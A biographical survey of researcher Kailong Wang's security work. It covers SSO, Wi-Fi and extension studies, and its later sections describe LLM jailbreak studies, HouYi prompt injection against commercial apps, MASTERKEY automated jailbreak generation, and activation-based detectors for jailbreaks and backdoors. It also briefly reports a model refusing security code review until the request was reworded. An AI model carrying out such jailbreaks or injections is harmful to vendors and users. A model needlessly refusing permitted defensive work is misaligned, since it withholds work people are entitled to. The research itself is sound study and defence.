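# Kailong Wang, security researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology

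## Education, early security research and the move to Wuhan

Kailong Wang is a computer security researcher and an associate professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) in Wuhan, China. Since 2023 he has worked mainly on the safety of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to write and answer in natural language. Companies that build LLMs into chatbots and other products promise that these products will refuse certain requests and keep to certain tasks. Wang and his co-authors test such promises. They have attacked commercial chatbots, looked for signs of unsafe behaviour in a model's internal computations, and argued for checking a model's reasoning with mathematical tools. Wang previously worked on the security of websites, phones and browsers.

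A safeguard is training or a filter meant to stop an LLM from producing prohibited content, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the LLM to produce it anyway. Prompt injection is input that an LLM-based application wrongly treats as instructions, so that it departs from its intended task. An attack's success rate is the share of attempts, prompts or applications for which it worked, and it can vary widely depending on which of these the researchers count. Black-box testing uses only a system's inputs and outputs, without access to its internals. A model's internals include its hidden states, which are the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system should do and proving or checking that it does.

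Nearly all of Wang's publications are joint work. The computer science bibliography dblp, which lists him as *Kailong Wang 0001*, shows only one paper under his name alone up to October 2025. That paper is Wang (2018), *Analyzing Security and Privacy in Design and Implementation of Web Authentication Protocols*, which is five pages long. The positions in his other papers therefore belong jointly to him and his co-authors. On many of the papers since 2023 he is the corresponding author, meaning the author who answers for a paper and often the senior researcher who directed it.

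### Singapore, 2011 to 2023

Wang studied infocommunication engineering at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore from 2011 to 2015 and graduated with first-class honours. He then became a research assistant to Jin Song Dong, a specialist in formal methods, at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where he worked on his doctorate in computer science from 2016 to 2022. In 2019 he was a visiting scholar at the University of Queensland in Australia. He stayed at NUS as a research fellow under Dong until 2023, when he joined HUST. His 2022 speaker biography for the security conference Hack In The Box, *Dr Kailong Wang*, lists his interests as mobile and web security and privacy, and protocol verification, and does not mention AI.

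Wang has given both 2021 and 2022 as the start of the fellowship. He names his department at HUST as the School of Computer Science and Engineering, while his closest collaborator there belongs to the School of Cyber Science and Engineering. It is unclear whether these are two schools or two English names for one. The date of his move is also slightly unclear, because a December 2022 paper already lists him at both universities, while HITB still listed him at NUS in 2023.

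Dong and Guangdong Bai are co-authors of every joint paper that dblp lists for Wang up to 2022. Bai was an earlier student of Dong's, whose NUS thesis was Bai (2015), *Formally Analyzing and Verifying Secure System Design and Implementation*. The title of Wang's own five-page paper also includes "design and implementation". The phrase fits the early research well, because the three lines of work below each compare the privacy or safety promised in a design with what the product does.

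### Single sign-on

Single sign-on lets a person log in to one website with an account from another, such as using a Google account to log in to an online shop. Users need fewer passwords, but the account provider can learn which sites they visit. Wang's first listed paper, written with Ye, Bai and Dong in 2015, was a formal analysis of a single sign-on system on Android. Two years later, he and his colleagues worked on the privacy problem.

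Wang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *A Framework for Formal Analysis of Privacy on SSO Protocols*, gave the problem an exact form. Take two users and two websites. A protocol protects privacy if an attacker cannot tell a world in which user 1 logs in to site 1 and user 2 to site 2 from a world in which the two have swapped:

D[C(user 1, site 1) | C(user 2, site 2)] ≈ D[C(user 1, site 2) | C(user 2, site 1)]

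Here C is the login process in the browser, the bar means that two processes run in parallel, D is everything around them (servers, network, other users), and ≈ means that no attacker can tell the two sides apart. The definition needs two users and two sites because with only one user or one site, the provider already knows the answer.

The team modeled the browser, network and servers in the applied pi calculus, a notation for processes that exchange messages, and checked the model with ProVerif, an automatic verifier for security protocols. They always treated the account provider as the attacker, because a malicious user or website could trivially reveal the login. They tested three versions of this attacker: a server that only analyzes the messages it handles, a server that also forges messages, and an otherwise honest login page containing a malicious frame.

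Their test case was SPRESSO, a protocol that other researchers had designed in 2015 to hide users' logins from the provider. It withstood the passive server and the malicious page but failed against the forging server. A dishonest provider can give one chosen website a wrong key, so that a login there fails at the final check. When the user tries again, the provider learns which site the user wanted.

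The attack depends on the user retrying the login, which Wang and colleagues reasonably assume most users will do. People also log in twice for other reasons, so a retry gives the provider only a strong hint. The two clean results deserve more caution than the flaw, because the model omits parts of the browser and would miss any attack that uses them. It was deliberately kept compact so that ProVerif could handle it, and it leaves out, for example, the referrer header, which a browser sends to identify the page a visitor came from.

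### Wi-Fi login screens

Company and university Wi-Fi usually requires a personal username and password. Before a device sends them, it should check the network's certificate, a digital proof of identity, because anyone can set up a fake access point with the same network name, known as an "evil twin". Many companies use the same password for Wi-Fi and internal systems, so an attacker who steals it can get into those systems too.

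In *Assessing Certificate Validation User Interfaces of WPA Supplicants* (2022), Wang, Zheng and colleagues examined the screens on which users make these choices. (A supplicant is the software on a device that logs in to the network.) They required the screens to offer no insecure option for the certificate check, to warn conspicuously when something is wrong, and to have a secure default for the second stage of the login, when the device sends the password. They tested the available settings on 13 devices and 16 operating-system versions, using a test network and its evil twin. Windows, macOS, iOS and Android all failed the first two requirements. Only Android, up to version 10, also failed the third.

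When users chose the secure settings, every device checked the certificate correctly. So the underlying cryptography worked, and the problem was that the screens made the check easy to skip. Vendors can fix those screens much faster than they could fix a protocol.

The team reported five vulnerabilities. Four have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and Google had found the fifth independently. Google fixed the reported problems in Android 11. Microsoft, however, replied that network administrators were responsible for disabling the Windows prompt.

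To learn how real users fared, the researchers also looked for Wi-Fi instructions from the world's top 200 universities and found public ones at 176. Only 74 universities gave secure instructions, which is 42% of those 176 and 37% of all 200. Many guides told Android users to choose "do not validate".

The second test took place at ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, where four of the seven authors worked. With the legal department's approval, the team placed an evil twin at the entrance of a research office for 40 minutes. About 400 employees were nearby, and the fake network collected the passwords of 166 of them without anyone noticing. Company specialists handled the passwords, which the authors never saw, and afterwards debriefed the employees and erased the data.

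ByteDance then changed its default login method, removed insecure options from its own apps and ran security training. A year later the team repeated the test at a main entrance for six hours. More than 1,400 devices tried to connect, and 14 passwords leaked, which the team attributed to older devices that could not use the new method or still allowed the insecure settings. The two tests are not directly comparable because their locations and durations differed, but the fall from 166 leaked passwords to 14, despite a much longer test, suggests that the changes helped.

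Wang and colleagues somewhat overstate the study's novelty when they call it the first of its kind. Hue, Debnath and colleagues (2021) had published on the same kind of network a year earlier, and reported expired certificates, outdated encryption and suspected reuse of private keys among educational institutions.

### Browser extensions

The Wi-Fi flaws were mostly due to carelessness. But the developer of a browser extension, a small program that people add to Chrome or Firefox, may be an attacker who deliberately makes false promises to users.

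For *Characterizing Cryptocurrency-themed Malicious Browser Extensions*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2022) monitored extension stores from December 2020 to June 2022, searching automatically every eight hours to catch extensions that disappeared quickly. They collected 3,599 cryptocurrency-themed extensions and identified 186, about 5%, as malicious. None of the 31 antivirus engines they consulted detected 84.4% of the malicious extensions. The magazine *Communications of the ACM* reprinted a shorter version of the paper in November 2025. In the subtitle of an accompanying commentary, *Cryptocurrency Browser-Extension Security*, De Cristofaro (2025) called the subject "a wake-up call".

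That shorter version, *Characterizing Cryptocurrency-Themed Malicious Browser Extensions*, describes the detection method. The team first filtered extensions by antivirus results, user reviews and download counts. They then trained five classifiers, one for each type of malicious extension, on the permissions an extension requests and the structure of its code. They tuned the classifiers to miss as little as possible, which produced many false alarms. Average precision was only about 0.35, so roughly two out of three alarms were wrong. The classifiers flagged 691 extensions. To remove false alarms, the team compared addresses in the code with blacklists and ran each flagged extension for about five minutes in an isolated machine. The training and test data together held only 55 malicious examples. The team reports a perfect detection rate on them, but the sample is too small to reliably estimate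 how many malicious extensions the classifiers missed, so 186 is best read as a minimum.

The final count was 75 scams, 65 phishing extensions (nearly all of them imitations of real ones), 22 that mined cryptocurrency or claimed to prevent mining, 16 that pushed advertising and 8 that led to gambling or pornography. Five of the 22 promised to block mining in the browser but did not. Owners of malicious extensions posted fake praise, so about 45% of these extensions had user ratings of four stars or more, compared with 40% of benign ones. The official stores offered little protection, and the Chrome Web Store had the highest rate of malicious extensions, at 7.1%.

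The authors treat their loss estimates, including the total of $1,006,610, as lower bounds because they could follow only the wallet addresses they found in the code. But a few large thefts, or even one, could account for most of that total. The median bitcoin payment was 0.00012 bitcoin, a few dollars at most, while one transfer of 21.39 bitcoin makes up more than two fifths of all the bitcoin they traced.

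The problem continued after the study. In August 2026 the antivirus company Bitdefender described 77 linked extensions, and security experts had confirmed that 40 of them stole information. Several started as sports-score displays, and a later update made them steal from users' wallets. A check at the time of listing would miss that change.

At ASE 2022, a software engineering conference, Ling, Wang, Bai, Dong and Haoyu Wang presented a related study of privacy-compliance violations among browser extensions. They examined whether extensions in general follow the rules on users' data, a broader question than outright theft.

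### Haoyu Wang and the group in Wuhan

Kailong Wang began working with Haoyu Wang, a full professor at HUST, during his years in Singapore. Haoyu Wang joined HUST from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications in January 2022 and leads Security PRIDE, a research group on security, privacy and dependability in new kinds of software. He co-authored both extension studies of 2022 and was one of the two corresponding authors of the cryptocurrency paper. Their collaboration grew as soon as Kailong Wang moved to HUST, and Haoyu Wang is a co-author of eight of the ten entries dblp lists for him in 2023.

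Much of that output continued the earlier research. WeMinT (2023) traces leaks of sensitive data in WeChat mini-programs, small apps that run inside the Chinese messaging app, and MiniScope (2024) looks for privacy inconsistencies in them. Two more studies in 2024, both with Bai, examined file sharing in Google Workspace and excessive permission requests in services that connect one app to another. Dong also remained a co-author, including on a 2025 paper about formal methods for AI agents. Wang turned to language models within months of the move, with a paper on prompt injection in June 2023 and another on jailbreaks in July.

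## The case for attacking AI products in order to test them

Wang's first papers on LLMs were collaborations with researchers at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The researchers argue that AI companies say little about how their safeguards work, so outsiders can learn how good the safeguards are only by attacking the finished product. Chatbots are harder to test than the login systems and Wi-Fi screens Wang studied earlier, because they may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. The researchers therefore had to repeat each attack many times and count the successes. The figures from 2023 are out of date because the makers have retired or replaced the models tested.

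### The group at NTU

Yang Liu is a professor of computer science at NTU. Gelei Deng and Yi Liu were doctoral students there in 2023, and Yang Liu was one of Deng's two supervisors. On a personal website, Deng describes an interest in using AI to automatically attack AI and other computer systems in order to test security at scale.

Deng and Yi Liu led the three papers of 2023. Wang was a middle author on each, eighth of ten on the first and fourth on the other two. NTU Singapore's press release about the third paper (2023) named Yang Liu as the study's leader and quoted both students, but did not mention Wang. For the 2024 workshop version of the first paper, dblp lists Wang last, a position that often goes to the senior author, and no longer lists Yang Liu.

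Up to October 2025, dblp lists about 64 works by Kailong Wang, counting a preprint and its published version as one. Haoyu Wang, his senior colleague in Wuhan, co-wrote 39 of them. Yang Liu and Yi Liu each co-wrote 13, and Deng co-wrote 10, all with Yi Liu.

### Jailbreaking ChatGPT in spring 2023

The first paper, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), appeared in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT. The researchers collected 78 jailbreak prompts that users had shared on a public website. They also wrote 40 questions that ChatGPT was supposed to refuse, five for each of eight categories in OpenAI's usage policy, such as fraud, privacy violations and adult content. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every question five times with each prompt. The 31,200 queries cost about $400, and the researchers judged the answers by hand.

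To see what the jailbreaks added, they also asked GPT-4 the same questions plainly. Two of the eight categories turned out to have no working restrictions at all, and this changes the result considerably:

| Prohibited answers from GPT-4 | Plain questions | With a jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All eight categories | 58 of 200 (29.0%) | 11,638 of 15,600 (74.6%) |
| The six categories with restrictions | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 7,738 of 11,700 (66.1%) |

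A jailbreak made a prohibited answer about two and a half times as likely over all eight categories, and about twelve times as likely where there was a safeguard. GPT-4's safeguards therefore worked quite well against direct requests, but failed two times out of three when people used a prompt copied from a website.

GPT-4 answered every question in the two open categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, with or without a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had banned these uses but not enforced the bans. They are probably right, but the questions may have been too mild to test this. One asked for the best way to target young voters, which a chatbot can answer without doing the sort of thing the policy prohibited, such as producing campaign material in bulk.

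The paper contains some careless numerical errors. Its text reports a jailbreak success rate of 87.2% for GPT-4, but that figure matches the counts for GPT-3.5 (13,603 of 15,600). Two of its tables also imply different totals for the whole experiment, 27,326 and 25,241 successes. The jailbreaks worked most of the time by either count, but the success rates are not reliable to a decimal place.

The authors also tested several versions of one popular family of prompts. A version from late February 2023 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, and one from early March succeeded in all 200. They explain that OpenAI had learned to block the older versions and users had adapted. "It is much easier to attack the model than to protect it," they write. A small trial of Meta's open LLaMA models found no safeguards to get past.

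Liu and colleagues used the differences between categories to argue that the strength of a restriction should match how severely the law treats the conduct. Jailbreaks of GPT-4 succeeded least often on harmful content such as harassment, at 45%, although the team read US law as treating this no more severely than the other categories. Among the six restricted categories, jailbreaks succeeded most often on fraud, at 76%, and the fraud statute the researchers cite carries up to 30 years in prison.

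The authors say that they are "not legal experts", and their legal comparison is weak. The provision they list for harmful content, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, mainly protects websites from liability for what their users post. Prison terms are also a poor guide to what a chatbot should refuse, because they reflect how serious a crime is but not how much a chatbot's answer would contribute to it, which may vary from a great deal to almost nothing. But the authors are right that OpenAI's protection was uneven and that nobody outside the company could tell whether this was intentional.

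### Applications built on LLMs

Many companies sell products that run on another company's model. They add instructions that tell the model, for instance, to act as a writing assistant or to weigh up a customer's decision. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (June 2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues examined whether a user could make such products abandon their task.

They borrowed an idea from web security. A website often builds a database command by inserting a visitor's text into a prewritten line of code. If the programmer was careless, the database can run part of that text as a command. Security researchers call this SQL injection, after the language used for database commands. LLM applications have a similar weakness because the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one piece of writing. Programmers can reliably mark text as data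 for a database, but LLMs have no equally firm boundary and may process data as instructions.

The team first tried known attacks on ten commercial applications, with little success. Some applications treated whatever the user wrote as material to analyze, so they analyzed the injected instruction instead of following it. The researchers then built a tool called HouYi, which uses black-box testing to search automatically for a working attack. HouYi succeeded against 31 of 36 applications, and ten vendors confirmed the problem, including Notion, a note-taking and document service with over 20 million users at the time.

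Liu and colleagues ran five kinds of attack, five times each, and counted an application as vulnerable if any attempt worked. This lenient rule hardly affected the total, because every applicable attack worked all five times on 27 of the 31 applications counted as vulnerable. The choice of targets matters more. In the early trial, the researchers had dismissed their successes on two general chatbots, sensibly reasoning that a chatbot is meant to answer any question. But both chatbots are among the 31, partly because they carried out requests such as writing a short program. The ten confirmed cases are therefore the most reliable part of the result.

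Of the five applications that resisted, three used models specialized for one job, such as storytelling or customer service, instead of a general-purpose LLM. Such models are less likely to obey an unrelated instruction. A fourth application processed the model's output in so many steps that the result of a simple attack was lost. The fifth combined an LLM with a text-to-speech model, and the authors suspect that a more carefully designed attack would have worked on it.

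The harm was mostly to the companies. Thirteen applications revealed what appeared to be their hidden instructions, which a competitor could copy, and the company behind the writing assistant Writesonic confirmed that its leak was genuine. Attackers could also use an application to get free access to the paid model it runs on. For one small product, Parea, the researchers estimated a possible loss of $259.20 a day, assuming that someone used its full capacity around the clock. They also mention losses in the millions of dollars, but that is a worst case, since at Parea's rate all 31 applications together would lose about $2.9 million in a year of uninterrupted abuse.

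### Written rules and enforced rules

In the third paper, *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an LLM to write jailbreaks. These succeeded in 21.58% of queries to commercial chatbots, compared with 7.33% for existing prompts. The team presented the paper in February 2024 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading security conference.

The paper also compares what four providers prohibited in writing with what their chatbots refused in practice. The authors sorted the policies into ten categories and asked each chatbot five plain questions per category. All four providers prohibited illegal uses, harmful or abusive content, adult content and violations of privacy and other rights, and all four chatbots enforced these rules. The other six categories varied:

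| Category | OpenAI | Google's Bard | Microsoft's Bing Chat | Baidu's Ernie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | written only | neither | neither | enforced only |
| Unauthorized legal, medical or financial advice | written and enforced | neither | neither | neither |
| High-risk government decisions | written only | neither | neither | written and enforced |
| Misleading content | neither | written only | written only | written and enforced |
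| Inappropriate content | neither | written and enforced | written only | written and enforced |
| Content harmful to national security and unity | neither | neither | neither | written and enforced |

Each of the three American chatbots failed to follow at least one of its company's rules. Ernie, the Chinese chatbot, followed every rule in Baidu's policy and also refused political campaigning, which the policy did not mention. The researchers could run only a small test on Ernie because it suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts.

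Five questions are weak evidence that a company does not enforce a rule. But this comparison may be the most useful part of the paper for non-specialists. It needs no jailbreak, anyone can repeat it, and a company that disagrees can respond by changing either its chatbot or its policy.

In later attack papers, Wang and various co-authors extend the approach to chatbots that consult documents, models that handle images, and cases where the attacker can alter a model's internals. dblp lists these papers from *Pandora* (2024) onward.

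### Does publishing attacks help defenders?

Publishing an attack makes it available to people who want to use it. The NTU group and Wang handled this risk differently in each of the three papers. They released all 78 prompts from the ChatGPT study, which were already public. After the prompt-injection study, Liu and colleagues informed every vendor and named only the three that agreed to be named, but they printed working examples. Deng and colleagues reported their jailbreaks to the providers and held back the full dataset until the providers had dealt with the problem, but they explained how they had trained the attacking model and put further instructions online.

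So in the third case they withheld the prompts and published the method for making more. This seems the wrong way round, because individual prompts soon stop working. In the ChatGPT study, jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-4 in 63.6% of attempts in the four categories that the third paper also tested. When Deng and colleagues later tried 85 existing prompts from similar public sources, the rate was 7.13%. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the two tests used different questions and perhaps different versions of GPT-4. Deng and colleagues attributed the low rate to defences that the providers had added without announcing them. A method for generating prompts is harder to block. In its press release, NTU Singapore described the work as part of an arms race and noted that a model that generates jailbreaks could produce new ones after developers had patched the old ones.

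The researchers defend their work by arguing that developers can use the same tool. In the press release, Deng said that manual testing was becoming too laborious and that automation "can ensure comprehensive coverage" of possible misuse. That claim is too strong, because a tool that finds some weaknesses cannot show that there are no others. But vendors' replies to the prompt-injection study support the general point that such attacks can help developers. Parea's developers thanked the researchers and said they were working on the problem, and another vendor planned to add protection and asked for advice. OpenAI has also employed Deng as an outside tester of GPT-4o and other products. There is less evidence that MASTERKEY helped developers. The researchers say that they were working with the providers on defences, but the paper does not report what the providers fixed.

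Another objection is that most such papers teach defenders very little. Javier Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, published by ICLR Blogposts in 2025, compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which computer scientists competed for higher scores at recognizing images. Rando distinguishes finding a new kind of vulnerability from exploiting a known one more successfully. Role-play is already known to jailbreak models, so another fictional scenario is not a discovery. A small variation that gets around the latest patch is not a discovery either, because patches do not remove the underlying weakness.

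By that standard the prompt-injection study does well, since it exposed a general weakness in products already on the market. MASTERKEY is harder to judge. Its model mainly rewrote known prompts to make them more effective, which is close to what Rando objects to, but the paper also reports the first successful jailbreaks of Bard and Bing Chat. Rando also records replies from colleagues, including that even modest papers bring people into the field and build shared knowledge, and that AI products have become more robust in practice. Rando accepts the second point, but mainly credits the closed, many-layered systems around the models, and points out that someone has broken every one of those systems in some way.

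Current jailbreak success rates are hard to compare precisely with those from 2023. Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of the field, cite success rates above 90% on GPT-4, Claude 3 and DeepSeek-R1, all old models by today's standards. They add that researchers measure success in incompatible ways. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets and unreliable methods of judging answers can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Both criticisms apply to the 2023 papers, which used about 40 questions and whose authors graded the answers themselves.

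Hong and colleagues also released a collection of 445,752 jailbreak examples for anyone to download. With so many examples public, withholding one dataset in 2023 can have done little more than give a few companies time to respond. Giving them that time was still worthwhile, and it is the purpose of disclosing flaws to vendors.

Researchers have since used HouYi to test defences, which is the best evidence that publishing it helped. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) used an adapted version against JATMO, a defence that trains a model for a single task, starting from one that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. This approach fits the NTU group's 2023 observation that three of the applications that resisted attack ran on specialized models. Suri and McCrae trained three small models to summarize reviews of beauty products.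 The attacks succeeded in about 10%, 11% and 25% of attempts on these models, compared with 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general-purpose model they had trained on the same task.

So the defence helped a good deal without solving the problem. Earlier evaluations of JATMO had used simple attacks, and testing it with a stronger public tool showed how much risk remained. Suri and McCrae also found that models that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack. This is plausible, but they compared only four models, and GPT-3.5 had an advantage because it had written the reference summaries used to score all four.

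Prompt injection has become more serious since 2023 because many LLM applications are now agents that read web pages and act on a user's behalf. Deng and Yi Liu have begun studying agents too, and dblp lists them as co-authors of a large 2026 study of security flaws in agent skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities.

An episode in June 2026 showed that reporting an attack can also set defenders back. Researchers at Amazon found that Anthropic's model Fable 5 refused to review code for security flaws but would help if they reworded the request. The US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, had read the researchers' report and called the reaction misguided. The researchers had worked with code whose flaws were already known or planted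 on purpose, and Moussouris argued that trying to stop the behaviour would only make the model less useful for defence. If she is right, Anthropic had nothing to repair, because the ability that alarmed the government is the one defenders need to fix their own code.

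## The case for detecting unsafe behaviour inside the model

A tester who sees only a chatbot's answers learns about a failure after it has happened. In 2024 Wang's group began looking for earlier signs of failure in a model's hidden states. They argue that a jailbreak leaves unusual traces there, so a small program that checks for them could stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user. In tests published in 2025, such a program distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary requests with more than 97% accuracy, though under easier conditions than a real product would face.

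Wang is corresponding author on all four main papers in this line of work, sharing the role on one with Tianlin Li of NTU. These papers are therefore better evidence of his own research programme than the 2023 attack studies, on which he was a middle author.

An LLM processes text in a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which transforms the result. Both layers produce lists of numbers. Researchers call each number the activation of a "neuron" and count the neuron as active if that number exceeds a chosen threshold.

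### Glitch tokens

The group first tried the idea on a fairly minor fault. Before an LLM processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Some tokens, known as glitch tokens, make a model behave erratically. For example, OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 could answer a question about the game studio Nitrome, but when the user left out a space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome" and the model's output was about curry.

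Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to repeat tokens, spell them and count their characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if it made a model fail at least one task, and found 7,895 among 182,517 tokens. This definition is broad enough to include an offensive word that GPT-4 refused to repeat. The team also noticed that the vectors a model uses to represent glitch tokens lie close together. Their tool GlitchHunter searches these clusters. On eight open models it found 63% of the glitch tokens, and 99% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens.

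In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked further inside the model. They tested a tenth of the vocabulary, recorded activations in the attention and MLP layers, and trained a classifier to sort the remaining tokens. GlitchProber found 64% of the glitch tokens in five open models, compared with 27% for GlitchHunter. However, the two studies did not count quite the same thing. The first study's results imply about 2,300 glitch tokens in Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, while the second found 6,425.

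All of GlitchProber's alarms were correct, but this is little evidence of the classifier's accuracy, because the tool prompts the model to repeat each suspicious token and drops the alarm if the model succeeds. Zhang and colleagues used the same task to define glitch tokens. They also shifted the activations of glitch tokens towards normal values, which repaired about half of them. This lowered Llama-2's score on a general-knowledge test from 45.3% to 41.7%.

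These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are obsolete, but research on glitch tokens continues. *GlitchPatch* (2026), which cites GlitchProber, repairs them by splitting the text differently, without changing the model.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers use coverage to judge how thorough their tests are. If a set of tests runs only 60% of a program's code, faults in the other 40% will go unnoticed. A neural network has no comparable lines of code to count, so in 2017 other researchers proposed counting neurons instead. For a set of inputs T:

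neuron coverage of T = neurons that at least one input in T activates / all neurons

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether coverage criteria work for LLMs. They wrote that jailbreaks kept appearing despite progress in black-box testing, and that the causes were still unclear. They compared five criteria on four open models, and neuron coverage was one of the two most reliable.

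In one experiment they started with 1,500 ordinary questions and replaced 500 of them with something else. The table gives the relative change in neuron coverage in the attention layers:

| 500 questions replaced with | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B | Gemma-2-27B-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of other questions | −2.2% | −4.9% | −5.1% | −4.0% |
| Plain malicious requests | −0.2% | +4.0% | −1.1% | −3.1% |
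| Jailbreaks | +5.0% | +14.5% | +18.0% | +5.2% |

In every model, jailbreaks activated neurons that ordinary questions did not, while plain malicious requests had no consistent effect. The measure therefore seems to respond more to a jailbreak's form than to its harmful subject. OPT and Pythia support this reading because neither has had safety training. Pythia has no safeguard for a jailbreak to get past, yet coverage rose most there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in jailbreaks may contribute. If so, a detector built on this measure would flag strange prompts, so it could block a harmless request in an odd format or miss a jailbreak in plain language.

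The researchers then built such a detector. It counts the active neurons in each attention layer and passes the counts to a small neural network, which they trained on 2,500 ordinary questions and 2,500 jailbreaks. It averaged 93.6% accuracy on the three models they tested. A widely used filter that looks for improbable text stayed below 48%, mainly because it missed fluently written jailbreaks.

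The false alarm rate depended on where the harmless questions came from. The detector wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of new questions from the same collection as its training data. On TruthfulQA, a separate set of questions about common misconceptions, it wrongly stopped 5% with OPT, 9% with Llama-2 and 18% with Pythia, a rate that would make a chatbot hard to sell.

Jailbreaks and ordinary questions differed most at the last token of the user's input, and in the larger models the difference shrank as the model wrote its answer. This finding, which was useful for the next study, means a detector can work before the answer begins.

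### Hidden-state forensics

Shide Zhou of HUST, the first author of the coverage study, also led the group's most ambitious paper on detection. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, present a detector called AbnorDetector, and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* accepted the paper in March 2026. Reading hidden states was not a new idea. Azaria and Mitchell, whose work the paper cites, had used them in 2023 to detect false statements. The new study applies one method to three problems:

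- jailbreaks
- hallucinations, which are false or nonsensical statements that a model presents as fact
- backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants during training, so that a model behaves normally until an input contains a certain trigger

The method has three steps. The researchers first collect normal and abnormal inputs and average the activations in each layer *i* for both groups. They compare the two averages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

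S(i) = cos(average for normal inputs, average for abnormal inputs)

A low S(i) means the layer responds differently to the two groups, so the researchers keep the layers with the lowest values. In the second step, they extract features from these layers at the last input token. The "Full" version of AbnorDetector uses the activations themselves, and the "Lite" version uses only the number of active neurons in each layer. For Llama-2, Lite uses 32 numbers in its main configuration, while Full uses about 65,000. Finally, they train a small neural network on labelled examples. Each of the three problems needs its own classifier, so AbnorDetector is a general method for building detectors.

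Zhou and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7b-chat, two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma-7b-it. The averages in the paper's summary are those of the weaker Lite version:

| Accuracy | Lite | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Hallucinations | 82.7% | 88.2% to 91.9%, depending on the model |
| Backdoors | 92.0% | 99.8% |

To detect jailbreaks, the researchers trained AbnorDetector on 400 ordinary questions and 400 jailbreaks, 100 from each of four sources, then tested it on new examples from the same sources. GradSafe, an earlier detector that examines a model's gradients, scored 65.8% and missed one type of attack completely. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers trained AbnorDetector on these four types of attack and used GradSafe in its original form.

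False alarms were rare, at 1% to 4% for Lite and under 2% for Full. However, all the ordinary questions came from a single collection, which the coverage study had also used for training. TruthfulQA raised the false-alarm rate in that study, and the new paper doesn't include a similar test for jailbreak detection. Even a low rate can be a problem when attacks are uncommon. If one request in a thousand were a jailbreak, Full's average rate of 0.8% would produce about eight false alarms for every real attack.

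The near-perfect result on backdoors is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the classifier on inputs containing the two triggers they had planted, a made-up word and a two-word phrase. A defender who has such examples could search each input for the trigger instead. The experiment does not cover the harder case of a backdoor that nobody has discovered. ONION, the older method used for comparison, deletes suspicious words without being given the trigger. At its strictest setting, it removed 87% of the triggers but also 22% of the words in the prompts.

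To test hallucination detection, the researchers gave each model a question with a ready-made true or false answer, rather than using the models' own mistakes, and the classifier had to tell which it was. Three of the four datasets supplied background information, which a false answer would often contradict. On TruthfulQA, which supplied none, Full averaged 68%, where guessing would give 50%. AbnorDetector is thus much better at detecting a contradiction with a supplied text than at detecting a falsehood without one. It also cannot prevent a hallucination, because it needs the answer first.

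AbnorDetector added between 5% and 12% to the processing time of the three smaller models and less than 2% to that of the 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the added time went into copying the activations out of the model, while the classifier itself needed less than a second for 1,000 inputs. The added time is therefore unlikely to keep a company from using AbnorDetector.

The group has since extended the idea from text to images. dblp lists an August 2025 paper, with Wang as last author, on detecting unsuitable images while a model is still generating them.

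### Access to the model

All these detectors need access to a model's activations, which the makers of closed products such as ChatGPT do not give to outside testers. Zhang and colleagues say that GlitchProber works only on open-source models, and they leave adapting it to closed ones for later research. Every model in the detection experiments was open. These detectors therefore cannot replace black-box attacks for testing commercial chatbots like those the NTU group and Wang tested in 2023.

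The method most naturally suits companies that run a model themselves. An outside auditor could also use it if a company granted access. Without that access, the public would have to trust the company's claim that its detector works, and the argument for the 2023 attacks was that outsiders should not have to rely on such claims.

The method also doesn't help much against people who download an open model to misuse it, since they can run it without the detector. Wang has studied this kind of attacker too, and dblp lists his papers from 2024 and 2025 on disabling safeguards by editing a model or its internal representation of the input.

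Companies would also have to adjust the detector for each model. Zhou and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.2 in Llama-2 but above 0.05 in the largest Llama 3.1 model. They acknowledge that developers would have to choose layers and thresholds again for very different designs. This is routine work for a large developer, but a small company that changes models every few months may find it a burden.

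### New attacks

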